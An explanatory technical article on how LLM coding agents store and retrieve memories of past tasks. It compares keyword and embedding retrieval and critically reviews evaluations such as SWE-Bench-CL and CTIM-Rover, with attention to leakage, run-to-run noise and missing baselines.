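# Memory of past tasks in LLM coding agents: when retrieved experience helps and when it hurts

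## How a coding agent stores and retrieves past tasks

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository in a loop. Given a request such as a bug report, it reads files, runs commands, edits the code and runs the tests, repeating these steps until it submits a change or exhausts its budget. The full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, commands, command outputs and edits, is called a trajectory.

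The model itself keeps nothing between runs. It works from the text in its context window, the limited stretch of input it can process at once. Space is short even within one task, because the window has a fixed size while the task's intermediate state keeps growing (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Code as Agent Harness*). The text disappears when the session ends, so an agent that fixed a time-zone bug on Monday has no record of the fix when it meets a near-identical bug on Thursday. The usual remedy is a memory store, a saved collection of records made from past trajectories that later runs can search. It is awkward to test whether this remedy works.

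Most of the experiments draw their tasks from SWE-bench or its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and never sees the tests. The benchmark scores the agent's code change by applying it and running the fail-to-pass tests, along with others (a median of 51) that check for new breakage. The resolution rate is the share of tasks on which all these tests pass.

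In *SWE-bench*, the average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average fix is about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to make the change. This is one reason earlier work in the same repository might help. *SWE-bench* now has many successors. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified, which has more reliable tasks; SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks; and versions for other programming languages.

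### Write, index, retrieve, insert

A memory store runs in four steps, and each lets in its own kind of error.

After a task ends, the system saves a record of it. The simplest store is a set of trajectories, which Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) define in *From Storage to Experience* as sequences of observations and actions, $\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle$. Raw trajectories are long, so many systems save a summary, a workflow or a general lesson instead (the Memory Transfer Learning experiments compare such formats). Records can include mistakes from the run, such as the hallucinations, errors in logic and useless attempts that Luo and colleagues list. A summary may make these mistakes worse by stating an uncertain guess as fact, and a system that never checks whether the fix passed its tests may record a failure as a success. Luo and colleagues also cite evidence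 that letting the store grow without limit harms the agent, because early errors spread through later records.

Sometimes the agent doesn't write any notes. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave a small Gemma 4 model, one of Google's open-weight models, a note-taking tool and asked it to use the tool after each edit. The model wrote a note in 2 of 16 runs on one computing service and 4 of 32 on another.

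The system next indexes the record by computing a key that later runs can use to find it. The key is usually a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, but sometimes it is the words themselves. A key made from the issue text describes what the user saw and may not include the cause. The key also stays the same when the code changes, so a record about a function that a developer deleted last month scores as high as it did on the day the agent wrote it. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge can be false and still look relevant in meaning.

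GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores each fact in its memory with citations to lines of code, and the agent checks those lines before it relies on the fact (GitHub, 2026). When GitHub planted false memories with bad citations, its agents caught the contradictions in every test case, though GitHub was testing its own product. The method suits a fact like "the version number must match in these three files" much better than a lesson like "reproduce the bug first", which has no line of code to check.

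When a new task arrives, the system makes a key from its description in the same way, scores the stored records against that key and retrieves the top few. A misleading record can rank at the top. The system can also retrieve irrelevant records, because it returns the highest-scoring ones even when nothing in the store is relevant. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum score, but there is no obvious value to choose. Fu and colleagues warn of such false retrievals in stores that nobody has curated.

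Finally, the system inserts the retrieved text into the agent's context, where it shares limited space with everything else. The agent may follow advice that does not fit the new task. When experience from an old task makes the agent do worse on a new one, this is called negative transfer. Even harmless text fills the context. In Renor's experiment, the notes machinery added about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every request. When the conversation grows too long, the agent's harness, the software around the model, compacts it by dropping or shortening the older parts. Renor had built the memory to reduce the forgetting that compaction causes, but on one of the computing services it led to more compaction, with 45 compactions in the runs with memory and 23 in those without.

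Jimenez and colleagues saw something similar when retrieving source files instead of past tasks. When they raised the limit on retrieved code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, their search found 51% of the needed files on average, up from 30%. But the resolution rate of Claude 2, their best model, fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, or from roughly 45 issues to 28. These are small counts from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about today's agents. They do show that a model can receive more of the right material and still solve fewer tasks.

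### Closeness in words and closeness in meaning

The retrieval step needs a measure of how close two texts are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

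Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Semantic retrieval uses this measure to choose records. SWE-Bench-CL, for instance, stores its embeddings in FAISS, a software library for fast similarity search.

Surface-form retrieval compares the words themselves. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, which treats each text as a set of words and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either:

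$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Keyword rankings such as BM25 give rare words more weight than common ones and correct for document length. Jimenez and colleagues used BM25 to pick source files, preferring it to embeddings because their texts were very long and the search had to match plain English against code.

A toy example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose a new issue reads "parse_date returns wrong day near midnight". The user is in London in summer, an hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The program converts each time to UTC before reading the date, so it assigns 12:30 a.m. to the previous day. The store holds three past issues. The embeddings are invented and have three numbers each, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. The new issue's embedding is (4, 1, 1).

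| Past issue | Embedding | Jaccard | Cosine | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parse_date returns wrong error for empty string | (1, 0, 4) | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0.46 | Missing input check |
| Timestamps shift by one day for users in Tokyo | (4, 2, 0) | 1/14 = 0.07 | 0.95 | Conversion to UTC before reading the date |
| Calendar shows Sunday as first day of week | (2, 4, 0) | 1/13 = 0.08 | 0.63 | Regional setting |

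For the Tokyo issue the cosine is $(4 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 0)/(\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{20}) = 18/18.97 = 0.95$. Word overlap ranks the empty-string issue first because it shares "parse_date", "returns" and "wrong" with the new issue. BM25 would probably do the same, since a function name is a rare word. Ranking by meaning puts the Tokyo issue first, and it is the only one with the same cause as the new issue, though word overlap ranks it last.

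Semantic retrieval found this record because both users happened to describe the same symptom, which doesn't show that it can find causes. The UTC bug could have been reported as "invoice appears in the wrong month", whose embedding might not be close. A leap-year error could also produce a complaint almost identical to the one from Tokyo, and the embedding search would then rank a record with the wrong fix first, with a high score. Word overlap is useful when the same function is at fault twice, because an exact match on its name is good evidence and an embedding may lose that detail.

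The term "semantic memory" has several meanings. In psychology, following a distinction Endel Tulving drew in 1972, it means general knowledge (Paris is in France), while episodic memory is the recollection of particular events (a trip to Paris). Engineers often use "semantic memory" for any store that a system searches by meaning, including a store of old trajectories searched by embedding, whose contents a psychologist would call episodic. Fu and colleagues use the term for evidence retrieved from the repository itself, such as function definitions and documentation, and call records of past tasks "experiential memory". From here on, the term has the engineers' meaning.

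### Memory in products on the market

Most coding agents that companies sold in 2026 use simpler methods than these. In Claude Code, the model by default keeps its own notes on build commands, debugging and preferences, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, and the model opens the other note files when it needs them. Codex's memory is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. When a user turns it on, Codex saves useful context from finished threads to local files in the background. Daniel Vaughan's commentary *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026) reports that Codex loads a 5,000-token summary each session and uses plain keyword search for the rest. Copilot stores user preferences and facts about a repository, and GitHub deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. In January 2026 Copilot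 loaded the most recent memories for the repository, and a search tool was planned. The feature became the default for individual subscribers in March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Cognition's agent Devin fetches items from a shared Knowledge collection when they are relevant, and Cascade, another Cognition agent, also decides for itself which saved memories matter. Corvoysier's *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own* (2026) presents funes, an open-source tool that is closer to a searchable store of past tasks because it indexes and ranks the session logs of several coding agents.

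In a live experiment by GitHub, developers merged 90% of the Copilot coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.00001). This is good evidence that short, checked notes about a repository are useful. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent should look up similar past tasks, because Copilot chose its memories by recency, and merges reflect developers' approval, while SWE-bench scores measure whether tests pass.

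### What a fair test needs

A test of memory needs at least a memory-off baseline, in which the same agent, with the same model and budget, attempts the same tasks with nothing retrieved. A different agent's score is not a suitable baseline, because any difference between the two agents would look like an effect of memory.

A memory-off baseline shows whether the whole system helps, but not which step failed if it doesn't. Oracle retrieval tests the retrieval step separately by giving the agent the past record known to be related. If the agent improves with that record but not with the one its own search returns, the search is at fault. If it doesn't improve even with the related record, a better search won't fix the design. Jimenez and colleagues ran this kind of test with source files instead of past records. Claude 2 resolved about 2% of issues with files retrieved by BM25 and 4.8% with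 exactly the files that the real fix had edited. When they also cut those files down to the code around the edited lines, the figure rose to 5.9%, which still left about 94% of the issues unsolved.

An irrelevant-memory control tests whether memory helps for reasons unrelated to its content, by replacing the related record with an unrelated one of about the same length. Extra text can change what a model does, and a record of a different bug may still prompt the agent to run the tests before submitting. If the unrelated record helps as much as the related one, the gain didn't depend on the record being related to the task. If it hurts as much, the loss may come from the added length.

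Leakage is harder to rule out. A record leaks when it reveals the answer to the task under test, for example because it comes from a duplicate of the same issue or from a later task in which the agent worked on the already repaired code. The natural safeguard is to store only tasks older than the one under test, as GitHub did when it evaluated Copilot's code review on past pull requests (memory raised precision by 3% and recall by 4%). The answers may also be in the model's training data, since SWE-bench fixes are public. Jimenez and colleagues suggest collecting issues created after the model's training date. Comparing the agent with and without memory cancels some of the effect of training-data leakage, because both versions use the same model. But the agent solves the tasks its model has memorised with or without memory, so those tasks leave little room to measure a benefit.

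Results also vary by chance. Language models give different outputs on different runs, and an agent that takes dozens of steps can finish in very different places from the same start. Renor's experiment measured how much this matters. Its memory was a reminder within a single task, not a record of past tasks, and it put the agent's latest finding back into its context after each compaction. The lesson about noise still applies to memory of past tasks.

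Renor ran 48 tasks with and without the reminder. The agent solved 29 with it and 25 without, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. Renor then preregistered a plan for 50 more tasks and ran them. The agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without, a loss of 10 points. Over all 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without.

Renor ran the no-memory agent twice on the first 48 tasks without changing anything. Nine tasks (19%) came out differently, and the number solved rose from 25 to 28. Rerunning the agent therefore gained three tasks, compared with an apparent gain of four from adding the reminder. In the first comparison, the agent with the reminder solved five tasks that the no-memory agent failed, but the no-memory agent solved all five on its second run.

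A paired test uses only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. There were six of these in the first 48, and they split five to one in favour of the reminder. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. Since 19% of tasks flip by chance, the standard error of the difference in resolution rate over 48 pairs is about $\sqrt{0.19/48} \approx 0.063$. An effect has to be around 2.8 standard errors for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, which is about 18 percentage points for 48 tasks and 12 for all 98. Detecting a gain of 5 points with the same probability would take nearly 600 tasks, with each version run once on every task.

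## SWE-Bench-CL: a semantic memory module and a test of unrelated context

SWE-bench treats each task as a separate problem, so it can't show whether an agent improves as it keeps working on one codebase. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranges some of SWE-bench's tasks into sequences to measure this. "CL" stands for continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another, ideally without forgetting earlier ones. The paper also proposes an agent with a semantic memory, but the researchers published the design before testing it, so the paper's evidence comes from smaller side experiments.

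SWE-Bench-CL uses the repositories in SWE-bench Verified that have at least 15 tasks, taking at most 50 tasks from each. This gives 273 tasks from 8 Python projects, with 50 each from Django (a web framework) and SymPy (a mathematics library) and the fewest, 19, from pytest. For each task, it lists the files edited by the reference patch, which is the fix the project's developers made. It treats tasks that edit the same file as possibly dependent, and by this measure 100 of the 273 tasks have a dependency.

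Two tasks changing the same file is weak evidence that one helps with the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, criticise SWE-Bench-CL for overlooking how relevant its tasks are to each other. When they labelled pairs of tasks for their own benchmark, their categories for unrelated pairs included "coincidental file overlap", in which two changes touch the same file for different purposes.

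The order of tasks within a sequence matters because a memory store should contain only records of the past. Joshi and colleagues say they ordered tasks by creation date and then by difficulty, easiest first. Difficulty is an estimate of how long a human would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Two issues almost never have the same creation time, so if date came first, difficulty would have almost no effect. If difficulty came first, an easy issue from 2021 would precede a hard one from 2018, and the agent could attempt the older issue with a memory of the newer one.

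Elsewhere the paper describes the task order as strictly chronological. But all 50 Django tasks are in the easiest difficulty class and all 50 SymPy tasks are in the easiest two, which suggests that Joshi and colleagues sorted by difficulty, at least when they cut the long sequences to 50 tasks. Anyone who uses the benchmark to test memory should re-sort the tasks by date.

### How the memory module works

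The agent is modelled on SWE-agent, an earlier coding agent. It can find and search files, view them one window at a time, edit them and run shell commands such as tests. An attempt ends when the agent submits a change, reaches a turn limit or makes too many errors.

The module then saves summaries of the problem, the solution and the reasoning behind it, along with the tools the agent used and whether the attempt succeeded. An embedding model, such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, embeds this record for the FAISS index. When the next task begins, the module embeds the issue text and any developer hints, and searches for the nearest records. It gives priority to records from the same sequence, meaning the same repository. It puts the top few at the start of the agent's first prompt, each with its success status and a relevance score, up to a token limit the experimenter sets.

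Some of these choices guard against the errors described earlier. The success status lets the agent see when a retrieved fix had failed, and the token limit keeps old records from crowding out the current task. Preferring records from the same repository is sensible because function names and test commands recur there.

The query is the weak point because the new task's issue text usually describes only a symptom, while a record includes the solution and the reasoning and so may name the cause of a bug. In the toy example above, the Tokyo record would mention conversion to UTC, but the new complaint about `parse_date` would not. The agent might work out after ten steps that time zones are involved and could then write a much better query, but the module searches only once, at the start.

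### The argument for searching by meaning

Joshi and colleagues argue for embeddings on the grounds that the fixes in their benchmark rarely look alike. They compared the reference patches of different tasks and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.11. Two patches with 50 distinct tokens each would get this score if they shared 10. They also used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The cosine similarity of these representations averaged 0.18, and only one pair exceeded 0.4. This cosine similarity still depends on shared words, so two texts that make the same point in entirely different words would score 0.

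Joshi and colleagues conclude that an agent can't rely on surface matching, and that its memory should look for similarity of meaning, such as the same type of issue or pattern of error. Low overlap between patches shows that surface matching will find little, but it doesn't show that semantic matching will find something useful, because the tasks may simply be unrelated. They could have embedded the issues and asked developers whether solving one issue in each of the nearest pairs would help with the other, but they report no such test.

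Patch overlap is also a poor guide to how well keyword search would do. A new task has an issue but no patch, so the search compares the issue with old records. An exact match on a function name can rank a record first even if the two fixes share almost no code. Averages can also hide good matches. If a store holds 49 records with a similarity of 0.10 to the new task and one with 0.60, the average is 0.11, but a search would still find the 0.60 record. However, only one pair exceeded 0.4, which suggests that near-copies are rare in this benchmark.

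Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *REM*, that embeddings can find a related task. They used 99 tasks and a pool of 300 past runs, with one run labelled as related to each task. Ranking by cosine similarity alone put the labelled run first for 63% to 66% of the tasks, depending on how they had summarised the runs. They didn't try keyword search, so this doesn't show that the embeddings were necessary.

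### The prompt poisoning experiment

Because a search can return irrelevant records, Joshi and colleagues tested what irrelevant text does to a model's answer, in an experiment they call "prompt poisoning". They took a target task B and an unrelated task A. A language model wrote one solution from B's prompt alone and another with A's issue and patch placed in front of it. They measured the difference between the two answers as

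$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos(r_{\text{clean}}, r_{\text{poisoned}})$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the answer to B alone and $r_{\text{poisoned}}$ the answer with A in front. Drift is 0 for identical answers. It averaged about 0.45, well above the 0.3 that Joshi and colleagues had marked as high, and they took this as a warning that retrieving past experience naively can degrade performance.

However, drift measures how much an answer changes, not whether it is correct. Most bugs have several correct fixes, and changing a wrong patch to a right one produces as much drift as the reverse. A related record should also cause drift, since the purpose of retrieving it is to change what the agent does.

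The paper also lacks a comparison of one clean answer with another. Two answers to B's prompt alone would also drift apart by some amount. The effect of the unrelated text is the drift beyond that:

$$\text{excess drift} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos(r_{\text{clean}}, r_{\text{poisoned}})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos(r_{\text{clean}}, r'_{\text{clean}})\right]$$

Here $r'_{\text{clean}}$ is a second answer to the same clean prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. The measured drift of 0.45 could mean that the unrelated text added only 0.05, if two clean answers typically drift by 0.40, or that it added 0.40, if they typically drift by 0.05. Joshi and colleagues don't name the model they used or say how many pairs of tasks they sampled, so a reader can't guess which case is closer to the truth.

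The test had very few target tasks in any case. The results cover targets that would take a human one to four hours, of which SWE-Bench-CL has 12, and targets that would take more than four, of which it has 2. The average is therefore based on at most 14 target tasks, however many unrelated tasks Joshi and colleagues paired with them.

Unrelated records look less harmful when researchers count solved tasks. In the study by Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, the agent solved 23 of 99 tasks with an unrelated summary in its context, and 23, 26 and 25 in three runs without memory. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that adding unrelated history to related history tended to cause a few more failures.

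### A failed comparison and an untested protocol

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether memory helps. They had several models, including CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write patches in a single step, with and without text retrieved from earlier attempts, and scored the patches with the official SWE-bench software. Pass rates were generally below 8.5%, often far below, and memory usually left them about the same or slightly lower. Since 8.5% of 273 tasks is about 23 tasks, a slight difference means a task or two, and Joshi and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

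SWE-Bench-CL blames the scoring software, saying that its packaged test environments fit the original SWE-bench but not SWE-bench Verified. It also points to "garbage-in, garbage-out", since most attempts failed and the memory filled up with failures. This second point is plausible, because more than nine in ten records describe a failed attempt, leaving few fixes worth copying.

The complaint about the software is harder to accept. The Verified tasks are a subset of the original benchmark, which *PatchRecall* (2026), a study of how to find the files that need editing, divides into the 500 Verified tasks and the remaining 1,794. Reordering the tasks doesn't change the code each one starts from.

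A simpler explanation is that these models were weak at the job. Three of the four named above have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none of the models could run a test or open another file. Claude 2, which also wrote its patches in one step, solved only 4.8% of the original tasks in Jimenez and colleagues' study when it had exactly the right files. Joshi and colleagues' prompt even included a list of files based on the reference fix. Whatever the cause, so few patches passed that the comparison could not have detected a modest benefit from memory.

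The full experiment would have run the agent through each sequence with memory and without it. After each task $i$, the researchers would retest the agent on every task it had seen so far and record its success rate $a_{i,j}$ on task $j$. Two of their measures are forward transfer and forgetting, each an average over $N-1$ of a sequence's $N$ tasks:

$$\text{FT} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i<N}\,\left[a_{i,i+1} - \bar{a}_{0,i+1}\right], \qquad \text{F} = \operatorname*{mean}_{j<N}\,\left[\max_{k \le j} a_{k,j} - a_{N,j}\right]$$

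Forward transfer is the agent's success on the next task after $i$ tasks, minus its success on that task with no experience ($\bar{a}_{0,i+1}$). This is the comparison with a memory-off baseline that a user would care about. Forgetting is the drop in success on a task from its best earlier level to the end of the sequence. The paper combines forgetting with the agent's success on its first attempt at each task into a single score, CL-F1, and hypothesises that memory will raise this score.

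Forgetting is an odd thing to measure in this agent. It is a serious problem for neural networks that train on one task after another, because new training can overwrite old abilities. This agent's model never trains, and its store still holds the record of its attempt at task $j$. A retest on $j$ would search with the same issue text and very likely return that record first. The test would then mostly measure whether the agent can copy its old answer, which is leakage, and it would inflate the score of any agent whose search works.

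Retesting also adds many runs. A sequence of 50 tasks needs $50 \times 51/2 = 1{,}275$ runs, and all eight sequences need 5,359, compared with 273 for one pass through the benchmark. Joshi and colleagues described the evaluation as ongoing, and the paper contains no results from it.

### Keyword search against embeddings

The module's design is based on the assumption that embedding search finds better records than keyword search. Testing this requires keeping the agent and the store the same and changing only the search method.

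Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent KB*, came closest to this for repository tasks. Their store for software tasks held about 3,000 problem-solving traces from three other datasets. The agent attempts a task, two helper agents retrieve experience and write advice, and the agent tries again. Using GPT-4.1 and three retrieved records, *Agent KB* compared text similarity, semantic similarity and a hybrid of the two on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark. When the query was a summary of the agent's log, the hybrid did best, solving 37% of the tasks. When the query came from a critique of the agent's errors, semantic similarity was stronger, at 33%.

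So the ranking changed with the query, and the differences may be noise. If outcomes vary between runs as much as they did for Renor, a single run of each version on 300 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 percentage points or more.

Chen, Liu and colleagues offer a rougher comparison in an appendix, where they ran 29 memory systems once each on 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One of the systems, judging by its name, is a plain keyword search that uses SQLite's full-text index. It solved 50.0% of the tasks and came 13th, among systems that ranged from 46.0% to 52.7%. The agent without memory averaged 47.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 29 scores span 6.7 points, and they would typically span about 6 if all the systems were equally good and varied that much between runs.

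This result provides no evidence that the more elaborate systems beat keyword search. But searching was easy in this test, because each store held the history of only 3 to 10 earlier tasks, all of which the annotators had judged relevant.

Two studies outside repository work compare the methods more cleanly. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 200 tool-use tasks, 50 in each of four simulated domains such as trading and travel booking, and let it retrieve three past episodes with either BM25 or embeddings. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned solved and failed problems into short cards of advice and retrieved them for 1,000 new problems in competitive programming and 1,000 in mathematics.

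| Study | Past experience searched | Keyword | Embedding | Hybrid | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tool-use episodes | 63.5% | 65.5% | – | 45.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programming problems | 71.5% | – | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematics problems | 95.5% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |

Memory led to about 40 more successes in the 200 tool-use tasks, and the choice of search method changed the total by 4. The better method varied by domain, and BM25 won one by 88% to 82%, a gap of 3 tasks, but lost another by 66% to 78%, a gap of 6.

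In programming and mathematics, no retrieval method raised accuracy, although the cards shortened the programming answers by almost a fifth. Zhao and colleagues suggest that keywords suit mathematics because theorem names and formula patterns recur, while programming problems with different stories can require the same algorithm. They didn't run embeddings alone on the programming problems, so the programming half of this explanation is untested.

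Embeddings have a clearer lead when an agent searches the repository's current code. On SWE-bench Verified, *PatchRecall* found that embeddings retrieved more of the files that needed editing than BM25 or TF-IDF did. In *The Recall Trap* (2026), a model resolved 41.5% and 47.2% of issues with two configurations of an embedding search, and 37.2% and 34.0% with the same configurations of BM25. That experiment used one model and one version of BM25.

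*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) attributes part of the usual advantage of embeddings over keyword search to weak keyword baselines, and recommends building the keyword index from whole files. In its tests, combining the two methods beat embeddings alone, and the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of search tool. When a query named no code, BM25 matched the embeddings after a single call to a language model to draft the missing identifiers. Zhao and colleagues similarly store 10 to 20 model-written keywords with each card.

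Embeddings' lead in searching current code may not carry over to a store of past tasks. Embeddings help most when the query and the matching text use different words, as bug reports and source code do. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026), a study of how to link issues and commits, reports that issues and commit messages often use different words too. If each record begins with the old issue, the search compares one bug report with another, and these are more likely to share words.

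## CTIM-Rover: a memory that lowered the success rate

In *From Knowledge to Noise*, Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025) ran their coding agent, CTIM-Rover, with and without a memory of past tasks, which they call cross-task-instance memory (CTIM). The agent did no better with memory in any version they tried. This is an early result from an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on only 45 test tasks.

### The method it adapts

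*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind CTIM-Rover and applied it to simpler tasks, such as answering questions with Wikipedia or doing chores in a text game. The agent first works through a set of training tasks. When it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. A language model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes on different tasks, and keeps a list of general lessons. The model can add, edit, upvote or downvote lessons. Each lesson starts with a score of two and is removed if its score reaches zero.

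On a new task, the agent sees the whole list of lessons and a few successful trajectories from the most similar past tasks, found with embeddings. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, this raised the success rate from 28% to 39% on the Wikipedia questions and from 40% to 59% on the chores. Lessons alone helped more than trajectories alone on the questions (36% against 31%) but less on the chores (50% against 55%). Replacing the similar trajectories with random ones lowered the success rate on the chores to 42.5%.

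The gain is much smaller with a newer model. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ExpeL on eight sets of tasks, none of them code repair. It averaged 80.3, compared with 79.5 without memory.

### What CTIM-Rover stores and shows

CTIM-Rover is built on AutoCodeRover (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which searches the code by class and method name until it decides where the bug is, then writes a patch. It can't search again once it starts writing, so an early mistake is hard to correct.

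Lindenbauer and colleagues used 401 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to build the memory and 45 to test it. They left out three repositories because of problems setting up their environments. The agent solved 183 of the 401 tasks, retrying up to three times and reflecting between attempts. Adding 53 successful AutoCodeRover runs on SWE-bench Lite brought the total to 236 successful trajectories.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 turned these into two kinds of lessons. The general ones cover good practice in any codebase, and the model could not name specific files or functions in them. The repository-level ones cover a single project's structure, conventions and common errors. A list built from $n$ successful trajectories could hold at most

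$$c(n) = \lceil \sqrt{n}\, \rceil$$

lessons, which is 16 for all 236 trajectories and 10 for a repository with 100. The cap was meant to keep the lists short and good. The agent saw all the lessons at the start of each task, with no selection for relevance.

The paper's sample lessons show how hard it is to write a useful one. One general lesson is to check that the methods the agent refers to exist and are spelled correctly, which GPT-4o presumably already knew. A Django lesson is to clear a particular cache after registering or unregistering a custom lookup. That looks like the fix for one old bug, and few later tasks will need it.

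Reflections may also have made the lessons worse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found that including reflections when extracting lessons cut ExpeL's score on the Wikipedia questions from 39% to 29%, close to the 28% scored by the agent without memory. They suspected that some reflections contained invented claims. Lindenbauer and colleagues expected trajectories with reflections to give especially good lessons and didn't test a version without reflections.

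In a separate retrieval step, CTIM-Rover embeds the new issue with CodeT5, a small model trained on text and code, and finds the successful past task whose issue has the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity is at least 90%, the agent sees that task's full trajectory. Of the 45 test tasks, 28 (about 62%) met this threshold. Lindenbauer and colleagues say the threshold ensures relevance, but they don't report checking any of the matches. Some embedding models produce higher cosine scores than others, so 90% may be less strict than it sounds.

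The choice of data may have favoured the agent with memory. Lindenbauer and colleagues balanced the training and test sets by difficulty and by how strict the tests were, but not by date, so the memory can include tasks newer than the one being tested. The 53 extra runs are another possible source of leakage, because SWE-bench Lite includes at least one of the test tasks, django-13933, and they don't mention removing test tasks from those runs. Any such leakage should have helped the agent with memory, but it still solved no more tasks than the agent without it.

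### Results in numbers of tasks

These counts correspond to the percentages in the paper. The last column is the average length of the agent's context when it wrote its patch.

| Configuration | Solved (of 45) | Django (of 22) | SymPy (of 9) | Other (of 14) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover, no memory | 19 (42%) | 11 | 5 | 3 | 11,414 |
| Lessons and trajectory (full system) | 18 (40%) | 11 | 3 | 4 | 17,545 |
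| Trajectory only | 18 (40%) | 11 | 3 | 4 | 16,143 |
| General lessons only | 16 (36%) | 12 | 2 | 2 | 12,272 |
| Both kinds of lessons | 14 (31%) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 13,201 |
| Repository lessons only | 14 (31%) | 9 | 3 | 2 | 12,140 |

The baseline is credible. AutoCodeRover's second version solved 46.2% of all of SWE-bench Verified in late 2024, according to *SpecRover* (2024).

One task is worth 2.2 percentage points here, so the full system's loss of two points is a single task. The largest loss, with lessons only, is five tasks. Lindenbauer and colleagues report one result for each configuration and no repeat runs, so the size of the noise has to come from elsewhere. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Between identical runs, the resolution rate had a median standard deviation of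 1.5 points. On 45 tasks, the same amount of randomness gives

$$1.5 \times \sqrt{500/45} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

for one run and about 7 points, or three tasks, for the difference between two runs. The five-task loss is then about 1.6 standard deviations. This is a rough estimate, since their agents and models were different.

A paired test gives a similar answer. The evidence for harm is strongest if the agent with lessons failed five tasks it had solved without them and solved no new ones. Even then, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

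All five memory configurations did worse than the baseline, but they were all compared with the same baseline run. If that run solved two or three extra tasks by luck, all five would look worse. AutoCodeRover's results vary between runs. In Zhang, Fan and colleagues' tests, it solved 57 of 300 tasks in one run and 78 at least once across three runs. The CTIM-Rover data are good evidence against a large benefit from this memory but weak evidence that it does harm, and a small gain remains possible.

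The 17 test tasks with no similar trajectory could have helped measure the noise. On these tasks, the agent in the trajectory-only configuration was the same as the baseline, so any difference in outcome would have been due to chance. Lindenbauer and colleagues don't report results for these tasks separately.

The token counts don't fit well with the simple explanation that extra text distracts the model. The retrieved trajectory added about 4,700 tokens to the average context, and the agent solved one fewer task. The lessons added only 700 to 1,800 tokens, and it solved three to five fewer. If the losses are real, they probably come from the content of the lessons. Memory shortened the average run from 11.2 turns to between 9.2 and 10.3. Lindenbauer and colleagues had hoped it would reduce exploration in this way, but the shorter runs were no more successful.

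### Two diagnosed failures

To find out what went wrong, Lindenbauer and colleagues examined two Django tasks that the baseline solved and a version with lessons failed.

The first, django-13933, asks for an error message to include the value the user entered. The code to change is in the function `to_python`. Both versions of the agent found it, but the one with repository lessons then looked at another function, `clean`, and did not return to `to_python`. The researchers noticed that one of the Django lessons contained the word "clean". That lesson was about redirects in Django's admin pages and advised keeping a path variable clean, which has nothing to do with the function. When they deleted the lesson and reran the agent, it solved the task.

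This explanation is plausible, but an agent can think of `clean` without the lesson. Zhang, Fan and colleagues had used the same task as the worked example for AutoCodeRover, which had no memory and also guessed at the start that a `clean` method might matter. The guess was sensible because Django uses that name for methods that validate form input. AutoCodeRover looked for the method in the relevant class, found that it wasn't there, and went on to `to_python`. The lesson may still have made CTIM-Rover stay with the idea for longer.

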